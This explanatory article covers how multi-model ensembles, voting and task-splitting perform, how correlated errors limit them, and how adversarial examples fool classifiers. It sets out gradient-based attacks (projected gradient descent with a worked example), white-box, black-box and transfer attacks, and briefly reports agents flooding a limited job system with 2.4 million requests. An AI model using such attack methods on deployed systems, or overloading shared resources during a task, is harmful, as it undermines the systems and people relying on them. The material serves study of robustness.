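# When several AI models beat one, and how well ensembles resist adversarial examples

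## What it means for several models to work together, and what an adversarial example is

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most of its behaviour comes from training on data. Many AI products now use several models, which may answer the same question and vote, split a long job between them, or exchange messages until they agree. Developers do this because they hope a group will get more answers right than one model would and be harder to fool when somebody tampers with the input. Both benefits depend on the models making different mistakes.

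### Models, tokens and agents

The definition of a model above is close to the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which reserves "AI system" for the wider product that combines one or more models with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The two kinds of model relevant here are language models, which take in text and produce more text, and classifiers, which take in an input, often a picture, and return one label from a fixed list.

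Language models process text in tokens, which are chunks the size of a word or smaller. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, but the figure depends on how a model splits text. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on its current Claude models. Developers pay for tokens, including the "reasoning tokens" that a model generates before its visible answer. Five models working on a problem usually use more tokens than one, so a fair test has to be an equal-compute comparison, in which both sides may use the same amount of some stated resource, such as generated tokens.

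The context window is the text a model can take in at once, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of a million tokens for the company's current models, which is enough for several long books. But accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills up. This is one argument for using a team of models, since each has its own window and needs to fill it with only part of the material.

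An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins as the task description. From that history the model chooses an action $\alpha_t$, say a search of a company's filings. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, here the search results, and the software appends both to the record:

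$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's way of choosing, $E$ is the environment and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". If the history is longer than the context window, the software shortens it.

A single agent is one such loop with one running history. It stays a single agent even if the model criticises its own work, because the criticism goes into the same history. A team, which papers mostly call a multi-agent system, has two or more model instances that divide a task or exchange messages. The line between them is a little arbitrary, since a developer who pastes a model's draft into a fresh window of the same model and asks it to check the draft arguably has a team of two.

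### Four ways to put models together

Suppose an analyst wants to know from a retailer's annual report whether operating profit, excluding one-off items, rose last year. Headline profit rose, but it included the sale of a warehouse, which the company disclosed in a footnote deep in the report. Without that sale, profit fell, so the right answer is no.

The simplest arrangement is a vote. Five models each receive the report and the question, none sees what the others write, and a few lines of code count the answers. If three answer no and two answer yes, the analyst gets a no. This is an ensemble, in which several models answer the same input and code averages their outputs or counts their votes. If all five answers come from one model sampled five times, the method is called self-consistency. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits a yes-or-no answer or a figure much better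 than a ten-page memo.

A router picks one model to answer each question. It might be a small classifier that detects accounting questions and passes them to whichever model does best on accounts. Routers often exist to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model, but they can also improve safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes filters that redirect many queries about cybersecurity or biology to less capable models. Since only one model answers the analyst, no other model can catch a footnote it missed. A router helps when the models are good at different things and it can identify the right one from the question alone.

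An orchestrator is a model that gives different parts of a task to other models, called subagents. Here it asks one subagent for the operating profit in both years, another to look through the notes for one-off items, and a third to check whether the company changed its accounting rules. When they report back, the orchestrator does the subtraction and writes the answer. An orchestrator decides on the parts after it has the task. A programmer could also fix them in advance, which Anthropic calls sectioning. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 coordinating more than a thousand subagents in its own tests. But a large team wouldn't protect the analyst, since only one subagent went through the notes. If it missed the warehouse, no other subagent can outvote it, and the error goes into the final answer unless the orchestrator checks.

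Finally, the models can discuss. Three of them answer separately, then each receives the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own over a few rounds. If only one has found the warehouse, it would lose a vote two to one, but in a discussion it can point the other two to the footnote, and they may change their answers. The two that missed the footnote may also persuade the third to change its answer to a confident yes.

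### Who may send messages to whom

Kim and colleagues sort teams by their communication topology, meaning the list of which members can exchange messages. They use four structures:

- In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their outputs.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work to subagents and collects their reports, and the subagents have no contact with each other.
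- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent over several rounds, with the aim of reaching a consensus.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator is in charge but the subagents can also send some messages directly to each other.

The orchestrator in the accounts example runs a centralised team, and the discussion is a decentralised one. A router does not fit the scheme because only one model does the work.

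*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes "independent" agents that work on sub-tasks in parallel and pool their results only at the end. In the paper's experiments, the final step only strings the outputs together, without comparing them or counting votes, so the team should not be mistaken for a panel of voters. A bad score for that team is evidence about pooling unchecked work and should not count against majority voting.

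The structures also differ in how many steps they take. If a single agent may take $k$ steps, then $n$ independent agents with the same limit take about $nk$ in total. A centralised team that goes through $r$ rounds, or a decentralised team with $r$ rounds of debate, takes about $rnk$. With ten steps, three agents and two rounds, the single agent takes 10 steps, the independent team 30, and the other two teams 60 each, before counting the orchestrator's own calls. To make the totals comparable, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent more. This matches the number of steps but not necessarily the number of tokens, because one step can be much longer than another.

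### Why ten copies are less than ten models

The formal definition of a team counts each instance of a model as a separate member. Ten copies of one model, each with its own history, are therefore a team of ten, as are ten models from ten companies.

Copies of one model differ far less, though, because they have the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). Their answers can differ by chance, since language models usually pick each token partly at random, or because the copies are given different instructions, documents or tools. Chance helps with slips, because if one of ten copies garbles a subtraction, the other nine probably will not. It helps much less with a misunderstanding encoded in the weights. If the model takes the sale of a warehouse for ordinary income, most of its copies will too, and a vote will only make the mistake look well supported.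 *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) argues that instances of one model can lose their independence before they interact, because they start from the same prior, and that several agents can then look like several safeguards while acting as one.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) offers a way to put a number on the overlap. A separate model turns each agent's written reasoning into a vector $\hat{z}_i$ of length one, and the measure is the average similarity over all pairs of agents:

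$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \langle \hat{z}_i, \hat{z}_j \rangle$$

A value near 1 means that the agents wrote much the same thing. This measure is coarse, and it compares text, while voting depends on which errors the models share. Two models can argue quite differently and still make the same mistake, such as missing a footnote. Error correlation is a more direct measure. It is the degree to which models fail on the same inputs beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

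Different models have different weights, and often different training data, so their outputs are more likely to vary, though this is not guaranteed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against assuming that mixing models will stop agents from converging on the same behaviour.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The idea goes back at least to work on spam filters in 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The name comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that slight changes to a picture could make neural networks misclassify it.

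The formal version needs a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a change $\delta$ (delta). The changed input $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker wants.

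A computer stores a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one of these numbers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and uses a budget, or epsilon, of 16/255, so each number may rise or fall by at most 16. The $\ell_2$ norm measures ordinary straight-line distance, which permits a large change to a few numbers if the rest barely change. A classifier that withstands changes limited by one norm may fail against changes limited by the other, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated norm and epsilon.

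Text does not fit this definition well. An attacker cannot change a word by one per cent, and swapping it for another may change the sentence's meaning, so attacks on language models need other limits on what the attacker may do.

### The gradient, and one step of an attack

To find $\delta$, an attacker usually starts from a loss function $L$, because random changes almost never work for most pictures. $L$ is a number that is small when the classifier is confident in the correct label and large when it is wrong. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

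The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x L$, is a list with one entry for each number in the picture. Each entry shows how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss. An attacker instead uses the gradient to adjust the picture and raise the loss.

Changes too small to see can fool a model because their effects on the loss add up. For small changes $\delta_j$, the loss rises by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g_j$ are the gradient's entries. If the attacker moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, every term is positive and the total is $\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$. This total can be large even if each of the 150,528 terms is tiny. Random noise of the same size raises the loss much less because its terms mostly cancel.

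That estimate holds only close to the starting point, so stronger attacks take many short steps and compute a new gradient after each. The standard one is projected gradient descent (the name comes from training, and an untargeted attack in fact climbs). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the step, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm is

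$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves any number outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a number was 100 in the original picture, the budget is 16 and the step size is 1.6. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 109. If the gradient there is positive, one step takes the number to 110.6. If the gradient stays positive, the fifth step would reach 117, so the projection sets the number to the limit of 116. The same thing happens to all the other numbers at once. After tens or hundreds of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

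If an attack finds an adversarial example, the classifier is vulnerable at that input. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a different loss function or a longer search might still succeed.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. An attacker who has the weights and knows the model's design is called a white-box attacker, and NIST's definition also includes knowledge of any defence in place. This is a strong assumption about what the attacker knows, but researchers use it to test the worst case, and it is realistic for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

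A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. Doing this one number at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. More efficient methods need far fewer, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need under 1,000 for a whole attack. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that it already gets wrong and gradually change it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary between labels.

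Some attackers don't need to query the target. They run a white-box attack on a substitute model, which they have either trained or downloaded, and send the resulting example to the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers. For instance, they may know a model's design but not its weights.

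### The same question in both settings

A majority vote among five models can be wrong only on inputs that at least three of them get wrong. This is true of both questions about warehouses and doctored photographs, so transfer matters to an attacker for roughly the same reason that shared misunderstandings matter to an analyst.

The analyst did not choose the question to make the models fail, so what matters is how often the sets of inputs they get wrong overlap, and a small overlap does little harm. An attacker deliberately searches for that overlap, for example with a gradient attack, and needs only one such input within epsilon of the original picture, however rare these inputs are. Five models could therefore work very well together for the analyst but defend poorly against an attacker. In both cases, each model's accuracy matters less than whether the models fail on the same inputs,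 which can't be determined from their individual scores.

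## Voting among models and the problem of shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. His theorem assumes that the voters' mistakes are unrelated, and language models do not meet that condition.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem is about a choice between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, which a group settles by majority vote. It has two premises about the voters. The first is competence: each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half. The second is independence, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

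$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, exactly three of them are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A majority of nine such voters would be right 90.1% of the time, and a large enough group would almost never be wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

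Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two premises are in tension, and that the promise of infallible large groups rests on unjustified assumptions. Self-consistency, where one model answers the same question several times, illustrates this well. Suppose that on three quarters of questions, each answer is right 90% of the time. The other quarter contain a trap, and each answer to them is right only 10% of the time. The average accuracy is still 70%.

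On any single question the answers are independent, because they come from separate random draws. But the model isn't competent on the trap questions, so voting lowers its accuracy there. Five votes get 99.1% of the ordinary questions right and 0.9% of the trap questions, or 74.6% overall. A million votes would get 75%. Across all the questions together, the model is competent, since each answer is right 70% of the time, but its answers are no longer independent, because one wrong answer suggests that the question is a trap and that the other answers are wrong too.

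### Counting effective votes

Score each model 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. Suppose these errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of models has error correlation $\rho$ (rho). The variance of the average of $k$ errors is then

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but never touches the first. An average of $k$ independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/k$, so the number of independent votes that would give the same variance is

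$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine voters at $\rho = 0.4$ count as 9/4.2, or about two, independent voters. The count stays below $1/\rho$, which is 2.5 here, however many voters are added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost exactly this with nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took the most common label from 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

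The majority vote of the nine models scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. In a simulation where the same models made their usual mistakes independently of one another, the majority scored about 94%. On two further datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed.

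People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models have in common. But when Kohli checked the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another.

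### Which models share mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time, but the average pair matched 60%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, random choice would produce a match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42%.

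This differs from $\rho$, which measures whether two models fail together, regardless of what they answer. Both matter for a vote with more than two options. If two of five models are right, they win when the other three each pick a different wrong option, but lose when all three pick the same one.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. Accuracy mattered more: on the smaller leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on roughly 74% of the questions they both miss. This may be partly because strong models no longer make the easy mistakes, and the errors that remain, which a vote can't correct either, are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer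 key.

Using models from different companies is only a modest safeguard against shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

Share trading provides a more extreme case. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) logged daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. These figures probably exaggerate the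 agreement because advice to hold did not count as a call, which excluded days when one model advised holding and the others advised buying.

Copies of a single model can make similar choices even when they are free to differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model all started building a game at once. Each could give any name to its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

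Agents' tendency to make the same choices is harmless when they pick a branch name, but it can cause trouble elsewhere. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and contexts to vary more.

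### Averaging estimates

Numerical answers might seem more promising than votes, because one overestimate can cancel out one underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The error of answer $k$ to question $j$, measured in powers of ten, splits into three parts:

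$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's general bias, $c_j$ is the additional error it makes every time it answers question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the part that changes from one answer to the next. Averaging $n$ answers divides the variance of $u_{jk}$ by $n$ but doesn't change $\mu$ or $c_j$. For the median model, $c_j$ made up 90.6% of the variance, so averaging could remove very little. Groups of thirty copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

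The copies weren't influencing each other. On any given question, their remaining errors were uncorrelated, as with the trap questions above. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically around two million, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the error that repeated on each question. Making the sampling more random on four of the models roughly quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the group's error by about 1% at most, so a group can disagree a lot without gaining any accuracy.

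A mix of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups made up of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model. The models were all fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

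*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Yet all but five of the questions (98.4%) were answered correctly by at least one model.

The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Correlation certainly lowered the vote's accuracy a lot, since fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, 74.6%, would have reached about 98% by majority. But the paper's conclusion that voting "does not help" is too strong. The vote beat the average model by ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models. It lost to Gemini partly because the weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest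 models' votes.

The 98.4% is a ceiling for voting and routing, since both can only return an answer that some model gave. Reaching it would require knowing which model to trust on every question, including those where only one of the fifteen is right. It is also a poor measure of the group's knowledge, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions ($1 - 0.75^{15}$), and no vote could identify which guesses were right.

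Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies this ceiling across 67 models from 21 providers. Let $\beta$ (beta) be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers then satisfies

$$\text{accuracy} \leq 1 - \beta, \qquad \text{gain over the best model} \leq (1-\beta) - a_{\text{best}}$$

where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the best model's accuracy. The proof takes one line: if every answer is wrong, picking one of them gives a wrong answer. The bound does not cover models that write a new answer after reading each other's, or averages of numbers. And a $\beta$ measured on ordinary questions does not carry over to inputs that an attacker has chosen.

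Pairwise correlation does not determine $\beta$, as Chen proves for any group of three or more models. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of question and two different trios of models, with the models in each trio labeled A, B and C.

| Kind of question | Wrong in the first trio | Wrong in the second trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
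| 4 | C | B and C |

In both trios, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In the first trio, all three models fail together on a quarter of questions, so the ceiling is 75%, and a majority vote reaches it. In the second, all three never fail together, so the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote gets only 25%. Individual accuracies and pairwise correlations therefore don't determine either the ceiling or the accuracy of a majority vote.

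Chen's explanation for the real data is that a small share $\pi$ of questions defeats every model, while on the rest each model errs independently with probability $\alpha_0$. With $m$ models,

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m$$

If $\pi$ is 5% and $\alpha_0$ is 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and ten all fail on 5.0%, and adding more has almost no effect. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. This underestimate grew with the number of AI models, as Chen's explanation implies, though the evidence is limited to 17 failures.

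Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar floor in a simulated job market. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them at random.

Guessing can hide this floor of shared mistakes. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that every model got wrong. When the same questions came without options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79. Much of a high ceiling on a multiple-choice test may therefore come from lucky guesses, which don't help someone who needs a written answer.

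The gap between the best model and the ceiling can be hard to close even when it isn't due to luck. On a mix of easier benchmarks, always picking a right answer where one existed would have raised accuracy from 92.3% for the best model to 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, which had to choose a model from the question alone. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain, a result indistinguishable from zero, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best one. Apparently, it is hard to predict from a question's wording which strong model will answer it correctly.

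### Choosing members for accuracy and low correlation

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of $k$ models consists of the $k$ most accurate. When errors are correlated, that panel may not be the best, because the second most accurate model may repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

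They describe the correlation with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that keeps each member's accuracy separate from the way errors move together. On each question, model $j$ gets a hidden score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

and makes a mistake if the score falls below a threshold that matches its overall error rate. $U$ is the same for every model and can stand for how easy the question is for language models in general. $\xi_j$ is the model's own luck. Here $\rho$ is the correlation of the hidden scores, which is usually higher than that of the errors themselves.

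In a very large panel the individual luck averages out, and the majority is wrong whenever $U$ is low enough to make most members fail. If every member has accuracy $\alpha$, the panel's error rate can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 12 models that Turkmen and colleagues tested on medical exam questions had an average accuracy of 74.6% and an average $\rho$ of 0.55. Those averages give a floor of about 18.6%. The best of the 12 had an error rate of 17.1% on its own, so even an infinite panel of average members would have done worse.

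The selection method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds whichever model provides the most information about the right answer, given the answers of those already chosen. On the medical questions, it chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then three models from other families, even though more accurate OpenAI models were still available. To combine the answers, it looks up each pattern of votes in labelled data and returns the answer that was usually right for that pattern.

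Turkmen and colleagues mostly compare this method with other ways of choosing a panel, but their results also allow a comparison with the best single model. These are average error rates on test questions:

| Questions | Best single model | Best chosen panel | All models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 17.1% | 16.3% (5 models) | 18.8% (12 models) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 15.1% | 14.1% (6 models) | 17.1% (13 models) |
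| Film reviews | 3.5% | 3.3% (6 models) | 4.1% (12 models) |

Careful selection beats the best single model by at most a point and takes five or six times as many calls. The true advantage may be smaller, since these panel sizes are the ones that did best on the test questions. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning. Using all 12 models was worse than using one, partly because 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns of votes, many of which rarely appear in the labelled data.

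Choosing models mainly for diversity worked badly. A rival method that penalised overlap more heavily selected a second model with 66.0% accuracy and a third with 66.8%. A majority vote of the three models had an error rate of 23.1%.

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows why accuracy usually matters more. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept the same one is

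$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In tests of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

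Low correlation helps more clearly when the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The mixed group had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, and scored 2.7 points higher on average. It scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the different models were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

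### When voting pays

The first condition is that the members are close in accuracy. Otherwise, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member alone, even if all errors are independent. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time.

For independent voters, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The strong model gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each, so they can't outvote it even together, and the ideal vote always returns the strong model's answer. Chen saw the same dilution in practice. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a plain majority vote scored below the trio's best member on average, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

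The members' mistakes must also differ on the task at hand, and a developer can check this only with labelled examples. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, combining different models and prompts, to check product labels for online shops. By the formula, they were worth only about 2.6 votes, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Kohli's nine judges were worth almost as many votes, yet the panel was usually less accurate than its best member. The effective number of votes therefore indicates redundancy, but a developer still has to compare the panel directly with its best member. *SynthAVE* also found that adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a model from a new family.

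Voting makes more sense when nobody knows which model is best. On the Colombian questions, one of the 15 models picked at random would have scored 74.6% on average, compared with 84.3% for the vote. Gemini beat the vote, but finding that out required questions with known answers. If such questions exist for a task, the best model is usually the stronger choice. Otherwise, voting is a reasonable way to guard against picking a bad model.

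Voting over repeated answers from one model corrects only its random errors, so it helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right. If a program can check the answers, for example by running tests on code, checking each one is better than voting, because the checker can pick out a right answer that only one model found.

The remaining condition is that the gain must justify the cost. The best model might improve as much if the whole panel's budget went to longer reasoning or to checking its own work. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues' five-model panel removed fewer than one in twenty of the best model's errors. That improvement could be worth paying for in a diagnosis, but hardly in sorting film reviews.

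## Splitting a task among models: what can run in parallel and what cannot

Models that split a task lose the protection of a vote, since each part usually goes to only one model. But together they can read more than fits in one context window, and they may finish sooner if the parts don't depend on each other's results.

### One research task from start to finish

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the team of models behind the Claude assistant's research feature. One example task is to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms.

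The orchestrator first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the software cuts down the window's contents once they pass 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The orchestrator then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and writes an assignment for each. For the board question, it might give one subagent the chipmakers and another the software firms. A good assignment includes a goal, a report format, advice on tools and sources, and a clear limit on what the subagent should cover.

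Each subagent then works in its own context window. It searches, reads the results, identifies what is missing and searches again, often making three or more tool calls at once. It may read dozens of pages but report only a list of names. The orchestrator combines the reports and can create more subagents if a company is missing. Once it has enough information, it passes everything to a citation agent, which matches the claims to their sources.

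According to Anthropic, the team found the correct answers, while a single agent failed after slow, sequential searches. The question suits a team very well because a subagent can look up one company's board without knowing anything about the others, and a mistake about one company doesn't affect the rest of the list.

Writing the assignments was difficult. Early versions of the orchestrator gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic later instructed the orchestrator to use one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

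### What the 90% gain measures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40 points to 76. In the company's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent.

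The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the team probably also had many more tokens and certainly had more context windows. A single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed much of the gap by searching for longer, or it might have filled its context window and lost track. The result also depends on the test questions, since Anthropic found that teams did especially well on questions with many independent directions to pursue.

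In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. But the 80% is a correlation, and it does not mean that tokens account for 80% of the team's advantage. It would take an equal-compute comparison to show whether tokens spent by a fifth subagent help as much as tokens spent by a single agent late in a long search.

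Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) is more cautious. It estimates that teams of agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and warns that they often take longer overall. This is compatible with the 2025 article, in which parallel work cut research time by up to 90%, because that figure compares the research system with an earlier version that ran its searches one after another, not with a single agent doing less work in total. The 2026 guide recommends parallel agents for thoroughness rather than speed. It also mentions developers who spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well.

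### Where to divide the work

Anthropic advises against splitting design, production and testing among different agents, the way companies often split them among people. An agent that tests a piece of code needs the reasons another agent wrote it that way, and each handover loses some of this information. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

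Anthropic recommends dividing a task by what each agent needs to know. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since it already has the background. Two agents can safely work in parallel if one researches market trends in Asia and the other in Europe, or if each builds one of two components that communicate in an agreed format.

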